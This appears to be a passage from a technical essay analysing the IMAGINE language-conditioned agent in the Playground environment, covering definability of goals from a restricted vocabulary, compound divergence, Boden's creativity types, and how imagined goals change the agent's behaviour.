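ten Cate and Comer illustrate it with the words "tallest" and "taller than". Anyone who knows who is taller than whom can find the tallest person, and the definition is "nobody is taller". The reverse fails. Suppose Ann is taller than Bea, who is taller than Cleo, and compare this with a world in which Bea and Cleo have changed places. Ann is the tallest in both, so the word "tallest" cannot settle whether Bea is taller than Cleo, and no formula containing only that word can define "taller than". Beth's theorem adds that Padoa's method never misses a case: whenever a first-order definition is impossible, a pair of worlds exists that proves it.

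The same method shows when a flower could no longer be described. Suppose the vocabulary lacks both "flower" and "rose". Two scenes could then be identical except that a certain red plant is a rose in one and a flower in the other, and every remaining word would apply to that plant equally in both. No combination of "and" and "not" can therefore separate flowers from roses, although "flower or rose" can still be defined as a plant that is none of the other eight kinds.

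For propositional logic, Koopmann and colleagues show how to find the definition when there is one. Applied to flowers, the steps are as follows:

1. Write down the facts about plants twice, the second time with "flower*" in place of "flower".
2. Because the other words settle what is a flower, the two sets of facts together imply that something is a flower exactly when it is a flower*.
3. It follows that the first set of facts, together with "this is a flower", implies "if the second set of facts is true, this is a flower*".
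4. The two sides of this implication share every word except "flower" and "flower*". By a theorem of William Craig, there is always a statement in between, which the left side implies, which itself implies the right side, and which uses only shared words.
5. That intermediate statement is the definition.

The definition may be very long. Koopmann and colleagues report that no known method guarantees an intermediate statement of less than exponential size, and that perhaps no such method exists. A goal language that contains "and" and "not" but limits the length of its sentences could therefore exclude the goal in practice.

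The theorem is also limited to first-order logic with all its connectives, and some logics lack the property. Playground's grammar lacks it too, for example, because the other nouns settle which plants are flowers, but no permitted combination of them picks flowers out. Even the first-order result fails if only finite worlds count. For example, ten Cate and Comer describe finite branching trees in which every branch has the same length. The shape of the tree settles whether that length is even. A first-order sentence that uses an ordering of the nodes can express this, and any ordering gives the same answer, but no first-order sentence about the shape alone can.

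This last failure hardly matters for goals like those in Playground. An object there has one type and one colour name from a short list, so a finite number of yes-or-no facts describes it. Propositional logic is enough for such facts, and Koopmann and colleagues prove that the definability result also holds in propositional logic.

The result is more troublesome for a designer who removes an abstract word and keeps the concrete ones. Suppose the owner of a household robot deletes "tidy". If tidiness depends entirely on where things are, and the robot can state where each thing is in a first-order language, it can still make a tidy room its goal. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*. The mental, for example, supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Van Benthem attributes part of the idea's appeal to its linking two realms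 without requiring that one be definable in terms of the other. Where Beth's theorem applies, though, the dependence guarantees a definition, which may be clumsy.

### Exclusions that hold

The most secure exclusions are goals that depend on a feature that can vary while everything the vocabulary describes stays the same. Size is one such feature in Playground. The agent perceives the size of every object, but the only word connected with size is "grow", which describes change. Two scenes could each contain a red cat and a red dog, with the cat larger in one and the dog larger in the other, and be otherwise alike, with nothing having grown. Any goal sentence that is true of one scene would be true of the other. By Padoa's method, "grasp the largest animal" therefore cannot be stated without new words, even if the designers add "and", "not" and "then" without limit. The same applies to goals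 that depend on an object's exact shade of red or on which of two objects is further to the left.

If the grammar excludes a type of goal, such as a sequence, an agent can't express any goal of that type until the rules change, but one new rule can allow thousands of them. Deleting a single noun excludes the least. It removes a few sentences, but broader terms still cover the object, and a language with "and" and "not" may be able to define it from the remaining nouns.

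The IMAGINE agent works only from its partner's sentences, so the word list limits it more firmly than the grammar does. Of the 136 new sentences it can eventually form by swapping words, 80 break the printed grammar rules.

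## In what sense a recombined goal is new

Colas and colleagues print all 136 of these sentences in a supplement to their paper. They generated the list by running the word-swapping algorithm on the social partner's sentences, which requires neither an agent nor the Playground environment. They call such goals "out-of-distribution" and argue that agents need to imagine them to make creative discoveries. It isn't obvious which distribution these goals fall outside, since anyone can compute them from the partner's sentences.

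### Which distribution

A distribution gives the probability of each possible item. In machine learning, an item is out-of-distribution if the process that generated the training data would rarely or never produce it.

Colas and colleagues base their use of the term on a contrast with earlier agents that drew their goals from a model of past images. Those agents stayed close to effects they had already discovered, while recombined words can describe something the agent has never experienced.

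For example, two-word goals can be plotted with the verb on the horizontal axis ("grasp" at 0, "grow" at 1) and the noun on the vertical axis ("lion" at 0, "tree" at 1). An agent that knows "grasp lion", "grow lion" and "grasp tree" has the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their convex hull is a triangle, and "grow tree", at (1, 1), lies outside it. An agent restricted to the triangle would never try to grow a tree, but an agent that swaps words can form that goal by replacing one word in a goal it already knows.

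When Colas and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the third reviewer objected that "out-of-distribution" suggests a technical meaning and that the paper would have to define the distribution. If the distribution is the record of past experience, every goal the agent hasn't yet met is outside it. But if it is a good model of that experience, such as a language model, new combinations of old factors can be inside it.

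The same three goals illustrate the objection. In the record, each of them has a probability of 1/3 and "grow tree" has a probability of 0. A model that learns the frequencies of verbs and nouns separately would give "grow tree" a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, because one goal in three contains "grow" and one in three contains "tree". It would give "grasp lion", which the agent has heard, a probability of 4/9. The new goal is less probable than the old one, but it is well inside the model's distribution.

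The reviewer seems to be right about the term. IMAGINE's goal generator is a model of past sentences, and Colas and colleagues describe it as a generative model of goals in natural language. An image model can also produce pictures that match none of its training images, and Colas and colleagues count those as within the distribution because the model learned from past images. By the same standard, "grow green tree" is within the distribution, because the algorithm derived it from past sentences. The two methods still differ in that swapping words reliably reaches the missing corner of the square, which an image model isn't guaranteed to do.

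The argument also shifts from new effects to new sentences, but a new sentence doesn't always describe a new effect. The partner never says "grasp any animal", so the agent has to imagine that goal. The partner does say "grasp red cat", though, and an agent that has grasped a red cat has already achieved the imagined goal.

### Same words, different combinations

Colas and colleagues say that the withheld goals are outside the distribution of the partner's sentences, although the individual words are inside the distribution of the partner's words. They use two measures from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) to make this precise.

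Keysers and colleagues wanted to test compositional generalization. In their example, the learner trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test includes "Who produced Inception?". They call the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. A good test set has nearly the same distribution of atoms as the training set and a very different distribution of compounds.

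Both measures use the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two distributions P and Q:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 0 if the two sets have no items in common and 1 if every item has the same share in both. Subtracting it from 1 gives the divergence:

- atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C_0.5, calculated on the atoms
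- compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C_0.1, calculated on the compounds

The exponents differ because Keysers and colleagues want the shares of atoms to match closely, but for compounds they care more about whether a combination occurs in training at all. An item that makes up half of the test set and 1% of the training set adds 0.07 to the coefficient when α is 0.5, but 0.34 when α is 0.1. A compound that appears only rarely in training therefore still counts as fairly familiar.

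The compound divergence between two sets of goals depends on which combinations of words one counts as compounds. For example, an agent might train on "grasp green tree" and "grow red lion" and be tested on "grow green tree" and "grasp red lion". Each of the six words makes up 1/6 of the words in each set, so the atom coefficient is 6 × (1/6)^0.5 × (1/6)^0.5 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. If the compounds are whole sentences, or pairs of a verb and a noun, the two sets share none and the compound divergence is 1. If the compounds are pairs of a colour and a noun, it is 0, because "green tree" and "red lion" each occur once in both sets.

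According to Colas and colleagues, their withheld goals have zero atom divergence from the partner's sentences and the maximum compound divergence. They don't print the calculation. Counting each sentence of the printed grammar once, with 64 goals withheld and 191 left for the partner, gives these values:

| What is compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| single words (atoms) | 0.22 |
| whole sentences | 1 |
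| verb + noun | 0.94 |
| colour or "any" + noun | 0.28 |
| verb + colour or "any" | 0.05 |

The atom divergence is about eleven times the ceiling of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set. One reason is that "flower" appears only in withheld goals, but the divergence still rounds to 0.22 without the flower goals. Most of the divergence comes from uneven proportions. "Grow" begins 49 of the 64 withheld goals but only 46 of the other 191.

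Colas and colleagues probably meant the weaker condition that every word in a withheld goal also occurs somewhere in the partner's sentences. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) later used a similar condition, requiring only that every atom appear at least once in training. All the withheld goals except the eight with "flower" meet that condition.

The maximum compound divergence of 1 is correct when whole sentences are counted as the compounds, but it means little because any split of a list of distinct sentences gives that value, even a random one. Keysers and colleagues instead count smaller combinations within each example, weighted to avoid counting overlapping ones twice. A random split of their question data then has a compound divergence of 0, and the splits they designed to maximise it reach only about 0.7.

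The compound divergence for verbs and nouns is more informative. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) also treats verbs and nouns as the atoms, in a dataset with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, and aims for a divergence above 0.6. IMAGINE's 0.94 is well above that, though the weighting differs. So the withheld goals are new mainly in how they pair verbs with nouns. The partner uses most of their pairs of colour and noun.

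A high divergence doesn't show that a goal is far from what the agent can handle, either. Keysers and colleagues found that their models' accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, but Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found the opposite. They kept the test set fixed and added nonsense verbs and sentence structures to the training set. This raised the compound divergence, because the training set now contained many combinations that the test set lacked, and accuracy rose with it, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. They conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general method, since a high value can mean either that the test requires more generalization or that the training data give broader support for it.

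The reply by Colas and colleagues therefore shows only that most withheld goals combine known words in ways the partner never does. The designers drew both the withheld goals and the partner's sentences from a single list of 256, so the goal space could be fixed in advance even if the two sets differed as much as possible.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

To explain novelty, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asks what a person's way of thinking already allowed. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden distinguishes three forms of creativity and argues that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as poetic images often do. Exploratory creativity works inside a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own rules, and finds things those rules already permitted, such as a new fugue. Transformational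 creativity changes the rules. In its deepest cases, Boden writes in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, people think something that, given their conceptual spaces, they "couldn't have thought before".

Swapping words is combinational creativity almost by definition, but a limited kind. A poet who compares two things may be the first to connect them, whereas IMAGINE's algorithm exchanges only words that the partner's sentences have already linked. According to an article on the three forms of creativity from IAI, a publisher of popular philosophy, creative ideas should also be surprising and valuable. "Grow red lamp" is a more surprising goal than "grow green tree" but a less valuable one, and the algorithm does not rank one above the other.

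Whether the agent explores a space or transforms it depends on whose rules define the space. "Grow green tree" is a sentence in the designers' grammar, so from their point of view the agent has explored. "Grasp red blue thing" breaks that grammar, but the agent hasn't transformed it, because the agent never had that grammar and was correctly following its own rules.

It is harder to say how a goal can be new relative to the agent's own rules. Thornton (2009), in teaching notes on Boden, asks in what sense a creative concept can be impossible if the agent can construct it. The natural answer is that the concept became possible only when the rules changed. Something like this happens in IMAGINE, where the agent cannot turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree" until a sentence from the partner puts the two verbs in the same class.

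Calling this transformational seems too generous. The classes change, but the procedure that builds and uses them stays the same throughout training, and the partner's sentences determine what it builds. If the space is defined as everything this procedure can derive from those sentences, it included "grow green tree" from the start. Word-swapping is a combinational way of exploring that space. A better candidate for transformation would be an agent that began to swap two words at a time, or worked out a use for "not", without a designer adding that ability.

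### Unlisted and unforeseeable goals

A goal is *unlisted* if nobody has written it down, and *unforeseeable* if nobody could have worked out beforehand that the agent might form it. Recombination easily produces unlisted goals. For example, allowing "then" in Playground's grammar would add millions of sequences that nobody had written down. But these goals would not be unforeseeable, because a program could check whether any given sequence was in the language before the agent ran.

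This also works for an infinite language. If a grammar allows "then" without limit, its sentences can't all be listed, but a parser (a program that applies grammar rules to a string of words) can decide whether a particular sentence belongs. For a designer who wants to rule out certain goals, this check matters more than a complete list.

The partner's sentences, regardless of their order, limit the goals IMAGINE can produce. Two words can be treated as interchangeable if any chain of one-word differences between the partner's sentences connects them. Every goal the algorithm produces can then be made by swapping one word in one of those sentences for an interchangeable word, because the algorithm's own classes of interchangeable words are never wider than these.

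The survey by Colas and colleagues describes a stricter standard from research on open-ended evolution, where a good system should keep generating more original solutions, so that nobody can predict its output. The survey suggests that people will have to judge originality partly by whether they find the results interesting. IMAGINE's goal sentences, such as "grow green tree", may be interesting, but they don't meet the standard of unpredictability.

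The same algorithm could imagine a goal that nobody could have listed when training began if its social partner were a person rather than a hard-coded program, because nobody would know in advance which words the person would use. If the person described the agent as having grasped a red kite, for example, "kite" would join the class that contains "lamp" and "lion", and the agent could then imagine "grow red kite". The algorithm would be unchanged, so the unforeseeable part of the goal would come from the person.

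## Which withheld goals the agent imagined anyway

Colas and colleagues kept 64 achievable goals out of the social partner's descriptions to test whether the agent could handle goals nobody had described to it. The same split can also test how well withholding descriptions restricts the goals the agent imagines, although they don't present it that way. They withheld most of the goals by leaving out a combination of words, and the rest by leaving out a word altogether, so we can use the list of 136 imagined sentences to compare the two methods.

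### The 64 withheld goals

The withheld goals come in five types:

| What the partner never mentions | Withheld goals | Imagined | Example of a swap that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| a blue door, a red tree or a green dog | 4 | 4 | grasp red door → grasp blue door |
| "flower" | 8 | 0 | none |
| "grasp" with "animal" | 4 | 4 | grow any animal → grasp any animal |
| "grasp" with "fly" | 4 | 4 | grow red fly → grasp red fly |
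| "grow" with "plant", "living_thing" or any plant except a flower | 44 | 44 | grasp green tree → grow green tree |

"Grow red tree" would fit both the first row and the last, and it is in the last.

The numbers for flowers and plant growth come from Colas and colleagues' table of withheld goals. Their text instead gives four flower goals and 48 plant-growing goals. The table and text probably differ in where they count the four goals, such as "grow red flower", that are about both flowers and growing plants. Both versions add up to 64.

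The types differ in how much the agent has to work out once it has the sentence. An agent that has grasped red lamps and green trees has already encountered both parts of "grasp red tree". For "grasp any animal", it has to use descriptions of animals growing to work out which objects are animals. Growing plants is harder, since food makes every animal grow but no plant. The flower goals are the hardest, because they contain a word that the agent has never heard. Of these difficulties, only the missing word affects whether the agent can form the sentence.

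### Leaving out a combination

The agent can form every withheld goal whose words it has heard, which is 56 of the 64. Its coverage, the share of withheld goals it imagines, is therefore 87.5%.

Each of the 56 goals differs by one word from many sentences the partner uses. "Grow any tree" differs by one word from "grasp any tree" and from 11 sentences about growing animals, such as "grow any lion". "Grasp any fly" is one word away from 35 of the partner's sentences. The agent also can't tell a withheld goal from one it hasn't heard yet. Early in training, it may imagine "grasp any chair" before the partner first says it. Colas and colleagues consider this effect marginal, because the agent hears all of the partner's sentences within the first few thousand episodes. After that, the withheld goals stay on the list of imagined goals.

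Withholding goals had little effect on the sentences the agent ended up with, as a count of the main sentence pattern shows. The pattern is a verb ("grasp" or "grow"), a modifier and a noun, and it allows 288 sentences without "flower". The partner uses 176 of them. The agent imagines the other 112, of which 56 are withheld goals and 56 are about growing furniture or supplies. If the partner had withheld only the flower goals, it would have used 232 sentences and the agent would have imagined the remaining 56, giving the agent the same 288.

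Knowing the words in a goal isn't always enough for the agent to imagine it. The agent knows "go" and "lion", but it never imagines "go red lion", which a person would take to mean walking up to the lion. The partner uses "go" only with places, and no sentence with "go" differs by just one word from a sentence with "grasp" or "grow", so the algorithm never learns that "go" can replace another verb.

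Designers could use this to keep a combination out. Suppose they want the agent to know all its current words but never form "grow green tree". "Grasp" and "grow" become interchangeable through pairs like "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", so the partner could stop describing the grasping of animals. Withholding those 35 more sentences would not be enough, because "grasp any red thing" and "grow any red thing" also differ only in the verb. The partner would also have to withhold the three sentences of the form "grow any red thing". With these 38 extra omissions, no pair of the partner's sentences would link the two verbs, or link an animal to a plant, so the algorithm could not produce a sentence about growing a tree.

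So the only way to keep this algorithm from producing a combination is to cut every chain of one-word differences that leads to it. Colas and colleagues had no reason to do this, because they wanted the agent to find the withheld goals.

### Leaving out a word

All eight of the missing goals contain "flower", a word the partner never uses, and swapping words cannot introduce a new word. "Flower" is the only word the designers withheld in this way, but one example is enough because the result depends only on how the algorithm works, not on training. Withholding "sofa" would have had the same effect.

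Withholding a word reliably removes every goal that needs it, so the method can't remove only some of those goals. By withholding "flower", the designers removed the goals about grasping flowers along with the goals about growing them.

It is also easy to undo. If the partner said "grasp red flower" once, an agent that had heard the partner's other sentences could form the other seven flower goals itself. A partner that follows a fixed program won't make this mistake, but a human partner who had agreed not to mention flowers probably would eventually.

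The success is also limited to the level of the sentence, since wider terms such as "plant" still cover flowers.

### The 80 sentences outside the designers' list

The other 80 imagined sentences are not achievable goals by the designers' standard:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| growing furniture | grow any sofa | 44 |
| growing supplies | grow blue water | 12 |
| pairs of place words that the grammar lacks | go left top | 12 |
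| opposite directions | go left right | 4 |
| two colours | grasp red blue thing | 8 |

Colas and colleagues call the last 12 sentences "syntactically incorrect" and the other 68 "syntactically correct but unachievable". The syntactic label is odd, because "go left right" has the same form as "go top left", a verb followed by two place words. "Go left right" fails because nobody can be at the left and the right at once. An earlier version of the paper described the difference better, calling the 12 "semantically meaningless" and the 68 "meaningful but unachievable".

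"Unachievable" doesn't fit all of the 68 either. It is accurate for the 56 sentences about growing furniture and supplies, since those objects never grow in Playground. The other 12 sentences are about going to places. Four of them reverse the words for a corner, but a person told to "go left top" would still go to the top left corner, which the agent can reach and the partner describes as "top left". The other eight contain "center", as in "go top center", which most people would take to mean the middle of the top edge. These 12 goals are unachievable only in the sense that the designers' grammar doesn't contain them, so the partner will never confirm that the agent has reached one.

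The agent may not read them as a person would. Its language encoder processes words in order, so "left top" and "top left" can produce different lists of numbers, and its reward function might accept different places for the two. Still, the designers' list leaves out some goals that make sense. If a goal counts as achievable whenever an ordinary reader could carry it out in Playground, the agent imagined 68 achievable goals rather than 56.

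"Go left top" is also puzzling because it differs in two words from each of the partner's four corner sentences, and the printed pseudo-code changes only one word at a time. The same is true of seven other place sentences, such as "go center bottom". The pseudo-code could also turn "go top left" into "go left left", which isn't on the list. The program that produced the list must have differed a little from the pseudo-code, perhaps by making further swaps in imagined sentences and rejecting repeated words. This doesn't change the coverage figure, because every withheld goal on the list can be made by changing one word in a sentence the partner says.

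### Two figures for precision

Precision is the share of imagined goals that are achievable. Colas and colleagues report 45%, but they also state that 56 of the 136 imagined goals belong to the withheld set, which is 41%. The earlier version of the paper gives 41.2%.

Leaving the 12 malformed strings out of the total gives 56/124, which rounds to 45%. That may be the source of the reported figure, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation. If the 12 place sentences counted as achievable and the malformed strings stayed in the total, precision would be 68/136, or 50%.

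Whichever figure is right, the agent spends much of its time on goals that the designers regard as hopeless. Once imagination is on, it chooses an imagined goal in half of its episodes. Of the 136 imagined goals, 80 are sentences outside the designers' list, so if the agent chooses evenly among the 136, it spends about 29% of all episodes on those 80.

Under the rules in the paper by Colas and colleagues, the partner treats an impossible goal like any other, so it does nothing to discourage the agent from imagining one. For "grow red lamp", the partner sets out a red lamp and a supply. The lamp doesn't grow, and the partner doesn't mention the failure.

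The partner doesn't mention when a tree grows either, so the agent has to rely on its own reward function to notice that trees sometimes grow and lamps never do.

### Filtering out meaningless goals

Colas and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the wasted effort, and leave both for later work. One is to choose goals by learning progress. The agent would use its reward function to estimate whether it is getting better at each imagined goal, and would practise the goals it is improving at. This should steer it away from trying to grow lamps, since it never improves at that, as long as its reward function doesn't wrongly count something else as success.

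They also suggest filtering goals by agreement among several reward functions. Each function would label the same stored episodes as successes or failures for an imagined goal, and the agent would keep the goal only if the labels mostly matched.

The idea is that known goals determine what a sensible new goal means. Reward functions that have all learned "grow" from goals about lions and "green tree" from goals about grasping should interpret "grow green tree" in much the same way. The partner's descriptions don't show how to interpret "grasp red blue thing". Colas and colleagues expected an efficient filter to improve goal imagination drastically.

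That seems too optimistic for this kind of filter. Even removing all 12 malformed strings would raise precision only from 41% to 45%. Most of the hopeless goals are about growing furniture and supplies, and the filter would probably keep them because their meaning is clear.

Reward functions can also agree because none of them ever marks a goal as achieved. If three reward functions mark "grasp red blue thing" as unachieved in all 1,000 stored episodes, they agree perfectly, so the meaningless goal passes. The agent could avoid this by comparing labels only on episodes where at least one reward function marks the goal as achieved. But a sensible goal that the agent has never achieved, such as "grow green tree" before the first tree grows, may have no such episodes.

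## From new sentences to new behaviour

IMAGINE's agent can form 56 of the 64 withheld goals, but the sentence "grow green tree" is of little use to an agent that can't recognise tree growth or make it happen. Colas and colleagues found that practising imagined goals made the agent better at the withheld ones, and most of the improvement probably came from growing plants.

### How Colas and colleagues measured behaviour

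Colas and colleagues trained their agents for about 100,000 episodes. Some agents began to imagine goals early in training, some about half-way through, and some never did. At intervals, the researchers tested each agent on every goal for 30 episodes and recorded how often it succeeded. The success rates below are averages over goals and, unless stated otherwise, over ten training runs with different random seeds. "Significant" means that a t-test gave a probability below 0.05 of a difference this large arising by chance.

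They also measured exploration by counting "interesting interactions", which are actions a human observer would take to be deliberate, such as carrying water to a plant. Each count covers 600 episodes and includes interactions the agent wasn't aiming for. They counted separately the interactions the partner describes, the withheld ones, and an "extra" set in which the agent brings food or water to furniture or to another supply, which has no effect in Playground.

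On the goals the partner describes, the standard agent succeeded 95% of the time. On the withheld goals, the results depended on imagination and on the design of the policy network:

| Policy network | With imagination | Without imagination |
|---|---|---|
| processes each object separately | 0.76 ± 0.10 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| processes the whole scene at once | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.04 |

Imagination raised success by 25 percentage points with the standard policy (first row). The improvement was significant whether the agent started imagining early or late.

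An agent without imagination never sets itself the goal of growing a tree, and the partner never says that trees grow. Yet when a tester gives it such a goal, it often succeeds (0.51). The agent therefore acquired much of the skill these goals require, even though they were outside its goal space.

### How the agent learns that plants need water

Only water makes a plant grow, but an agent that has practised only on animals brings plants food as often as water, so it can succeed at most about half the time.

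As the agent practises imagined goals such as "grow green tree", its own reward function gradually shifts it towards using water. Colas and colleagues call this *behavioural adaptation*.

It works because the reward function and the policy must learn different things about growing. The reward function judges growth mainly by an object's change in size, so what it learned from lions applies to trees. The policy has to choose a supply, and what it learned about supplies from lions is partly wrong for trees. The agent can therefore judge correctly whether a tree has grown before it can reliably make one grow.

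Hindsight replay lets the agent use stored experience to learn about goals other than the one it was pursuing. For each stored step it trains on, the agent uses its reward function to check 40 candidate goals, and half the time it picks one that the function counts as achieved, if there is one. Errors in the reward function would therefore also affect what the agent learns about these goals.

The social partner also makes this easier than it sounds. It supplies water for every plant-growing goal, and only the third object in the scene is random, so the agent doesn't have to learn to look for water during practice. Food would seldom appear under that rule, so the tests in which agents brought food half the time must have provided both supplies. Colas and colleagues did not test whether the agent would adapt as well if it had to choose between the two supplies every time.

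Of the 64 withheld goals, 44 involve growing plants, so progress on these alone could explain nearly all of the improvement. Suppose an agent without imagination succeeded at half of its attempts to grow plants, failed all eight flower goals, and always achieved the other 12. Its average would be (22 + 12)/64 = 0.53, close to the reported 0.51. To reach 0.76 with the other results unchanged, it would have to succeed at about 83% of its attempts to grow plants. This rough calculation fits what Colas and colleagues report for each type of goal.

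### Results for the five types of withheld goal

Without imagination, the policy did so well on three of the five types that imagination could improve its results only slightly. These types were unfamiliar pairs of colour and object ("grasp red tree"), grasping by category ("grasp any animal") and grasping flies. The policy had learned both parts of each goal separately, and combining them required no new technique.

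A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues suggested that imagination helps because "learning a reward model that generalizes is easier than learning a policy that generalizes". That fits the plant goals, where the reward function generalized better than the policy, but it may not hold more widely. Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) found in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper about the networks, that the reward function seemed to generalize less well than the policy, especially on unfamiliar pairs of colour and object and on grasping flies. They warn that the comparison is imperfect because they scored the reward function on separately collected episodes, which may not reflect how well it worked during the agent's training.

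The policy and the reward function are separate networks, so the policy can generalize better to a new goal than the reward function does. Practice at grasping red lamps and green trees can teach a policy to grasp red trees, even if the reward function would have scored the result wrongly. So imagined goals should help most where the agent can already judge success but can't yet achieve it reliably.

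Both the reward function and the policy generalized poorly to the flower goals. The agent doesn't simply ignore the unknown word and grasp something red. According to Karch and colleagues, the word disturbs the encoding of the whole sentence. This is probably because the language encoder has a separate set of weights for each word, which start at small random values and change only when the word occurs in training. "Flower" never occurs, so its weights stay random and in effect add noise to the encoding of "grasp red flower".

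The agent learns to grasp flowers because the partner still describes them with broader terms such as "plant". It fails at goals that use the word "flower" because nothing in its training connects that word to the object.

### The same sentences with different networks

The comparison of policy networks is the best evidence that new sentences are not enough to produce new behaviour. The standard policy is modular and shares one network across objects, as the reward function does, while the flat policy takes in the whole scene at once.

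Both kinds of agent imagined goals in the same way, but only the modular one benefited. The difference between the flat policy's 0.15 and 0.17 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66), whereas for the modular policy p was below 0.0001. Imagining goals also did not make the flat policy explore more. Colas and colleagues report that it could not use the rewards for imagined goals to adapt its behaviour.

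The flat policy was a weak learner, though. It succeeded at only 40% of the goals the partner described, so its failure on imagined goals may be due more to this general weakness than to anything about imagination. The comparison would be more informative if the flat policy had done well on described goals and still failed to benefit from imagination.

The agents' reward functions also differed. Colas and colleagues gave both agents the modular design, because a flat reward function, which had an F1 of only 0.60 on described goals, was too inaccurate to train a policy. But each agent trained its reward function on its own episodes, and a less skilled agent produces fewer useful examples.

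Karch and colleagues first trained a reward function on 50,000 episodes of random actions. It performed poorly because random movement rarely achieves some of the goals, so the episodes contained few examples of success at them. They had to use episodes from an agent that was learning to pursue goals instead. The reward function therefore guides the agent's behaviour but also depends partly on it.

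The modular policy's advantage seems to come from sharing what the network learns across objects. The weights that pick out each object's relevant features don't explain it, because the flat policy used such weights too, and a version that simply joined the goal to the description of the scene did about as well.

Another test by Karch and colleagues separates judgement from behaviour more cleanly. They trained a policy in scenes with three objects and tested it with more. It did reasonably well on described goals with up to ten objects, but its success on withheld goals dropped quickly. Extra objects should have little effect on the reward function, because it checks whether *any* object satisfies the goal, and irrelevant objects don't change the answer. The policy adds up a contribution from every object, so each extra one changes the sum. Adding objects can therefore prevent the agent from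 achieving a goal even when the goal's wording and conditions for success stay the same.

In the other test, Karch and colleagues extended the reward function to judge pairs of objects instead of single ones. They relabelled recorded episodes with goals such as "grasp any right_of dog thing", which means grasping something that was to the right of a dog at the start. The new reward function had an F1 of 0.92 on the two-object goals it trained on and 0.97 on new ones, but there were only two new ones, so the second figure is weak evidence of generalization. The test shows that adding "right_of" to the vocabulary would have achieved little without a change to the network. It doesn't show that an agent could learn to carry out two-object goals, because it involved no policy.

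### Changing what the agent imagines

Colas and colleagues also kept the networks fixed and changed the goals. They compared word-swapping with four altered generators:

- The *half-coverage* generator discards a random half of the goals that word-swapping would have produced.
- The *lower-precision* generator adds a random string of known words for every imagined goal outside the withheld set.
- The *oracle* produces only withheld goals, including the eight about flowers that the agent can't form itself.
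- The *random* generator replaces every imagined goal with a random string of known words.

The workshop paper by Karch and colleagues gives the coverage and precision of each:

| Generator | Coverage | Precision | Success on withheld goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| word-swapping | 0.87 | 0.45 | better than no imagination |
| oracle | 1 | 1 | about the same as word-swapping |
| half coverage | 0.44 | 0.45 | better than no imagination |
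| lower precision | 0.87 | 0.30 | no significant improvement |
| random strings | about 0 | about 0 | no significant improvement |

The results with random strings rule out the possibility that IMAGINE improved only because it trained on extra, noisy inputs. Such training can sometimes make a network generalize better whatever the inputs mean, but in that case random strings should have helped as well. In a further control, the researchers replaced the encoded sentences with random lists of numbers, and this had no significant effect either.

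Unlike word-swapping, the oracle wasted no practice on lamps and supplied the flower sentences, but overall success was about the same. Mastering the flower goals could have added up to 8/64, or 12.5 percentage points, to the average. Colas and colleagues don't report the oracle's results for flowers separately, but they say agents "cannot hope to learn" these goals because the reward function generalizes to them so poorly. Even when given the sentence, an agent can't learn to grasp a flower by practising if it can't tell when it has succeeded.

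Lower precision seems to have done more damage than lower coverage, perhaps partly because it leaves less time to practise withheld goals. Agents spend half of their episodes on imagined goals, so a fall in precision from 0.45 to 0.30 reduces the share of all episodes spent on withheld goals from about 22% to 15%. Halving coverage leaves that share unchanged and gives each remaining goal twice as much practice. But the oracle raises the share to 50% without a clear benefit, so practice time can't fully explain the difference. The random strings may also do harm, because the reward function can return a reward for "lion grow top any" in some arbitrary situation, and the policy will then train on it. "Grow red lamp" at least has a clear condition for success, even though the agent never meets it.

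Imagination at a precision of 0.30 may still help, since a modest improvement could easily fail to reach significance with ten runs per condition.

### Improvement on goals the agent never imagined

In each run, the half-coverage generator blocked a different random half of the goals, so the agent could practise some plant-growing goals but not others. Colas and colleagues tested both, which allows the two groups to be compared.

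The agent did not do significantly better on the plant goals it had imagined than on those it hadn't. On both groups, it did significantly better than agents without imagination. Practice at growing a green tree apparently helps with growing a blue cactus, even if the agent never forms the sentence "grow blue cactus".

This is discouraging for someone hoping to limit an agent by removing goal sentences. The agent can't set itself a missing goal, but it can still learn the skill from similar goals and use it when somebody else gives it the sentence. In this case, though, about 22 of the 44 plant-growing goals would remain in a typical run, usually including some with the same plant or colour as a blocked goal. So the result doesn't show that an agent would learn just as well if a designer removed all but one of the plant-growing goals.

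### Watering the furniture

Agents with imagination brought food and water to furniture and to other supplies more often than agents without it. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll.

In this case, the sentences did affect behaviour. Only generators that produced goals outside the withheld set increased these extra interactions. The oracle never produces "grow any lamp", and its agents showed no such increase, although they explored the withheld interactions more than any other agents did. So the word-swapping algorithm's mistakes led the agent to try interactions that no sentence in the designers' grammar described.

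Trying to grow furniture is wasted effort in Playground, where furniture never grows, but it could be useful exploration in a different world. The agent can't know in advance which things grow, and it made the same kind of guess to discover that trees do. If the designers had secretly made sofas respond to water, word-swapping would have given the agent a reason to try watering them, but the oracle would not have.

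Agents using the lower-precision and random generators explored the familiar interactions that the partner describes less than agents with no imagination did. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the time spent on meaningless goals. Agents using word-swapping explored these interactions about as much as agents with no imagination.

Surprisingly, agents with half coverage, which imagined half as many goals, explored the withheld interactions more than agents that imagined the full set. The researchers' explanation is that agents with fewer goals to practise probably learned to achieve each one more reliably. If so, a larger goal space can lead to less varied behaviour when practice time is fixed.

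### A partner who is mostly absent

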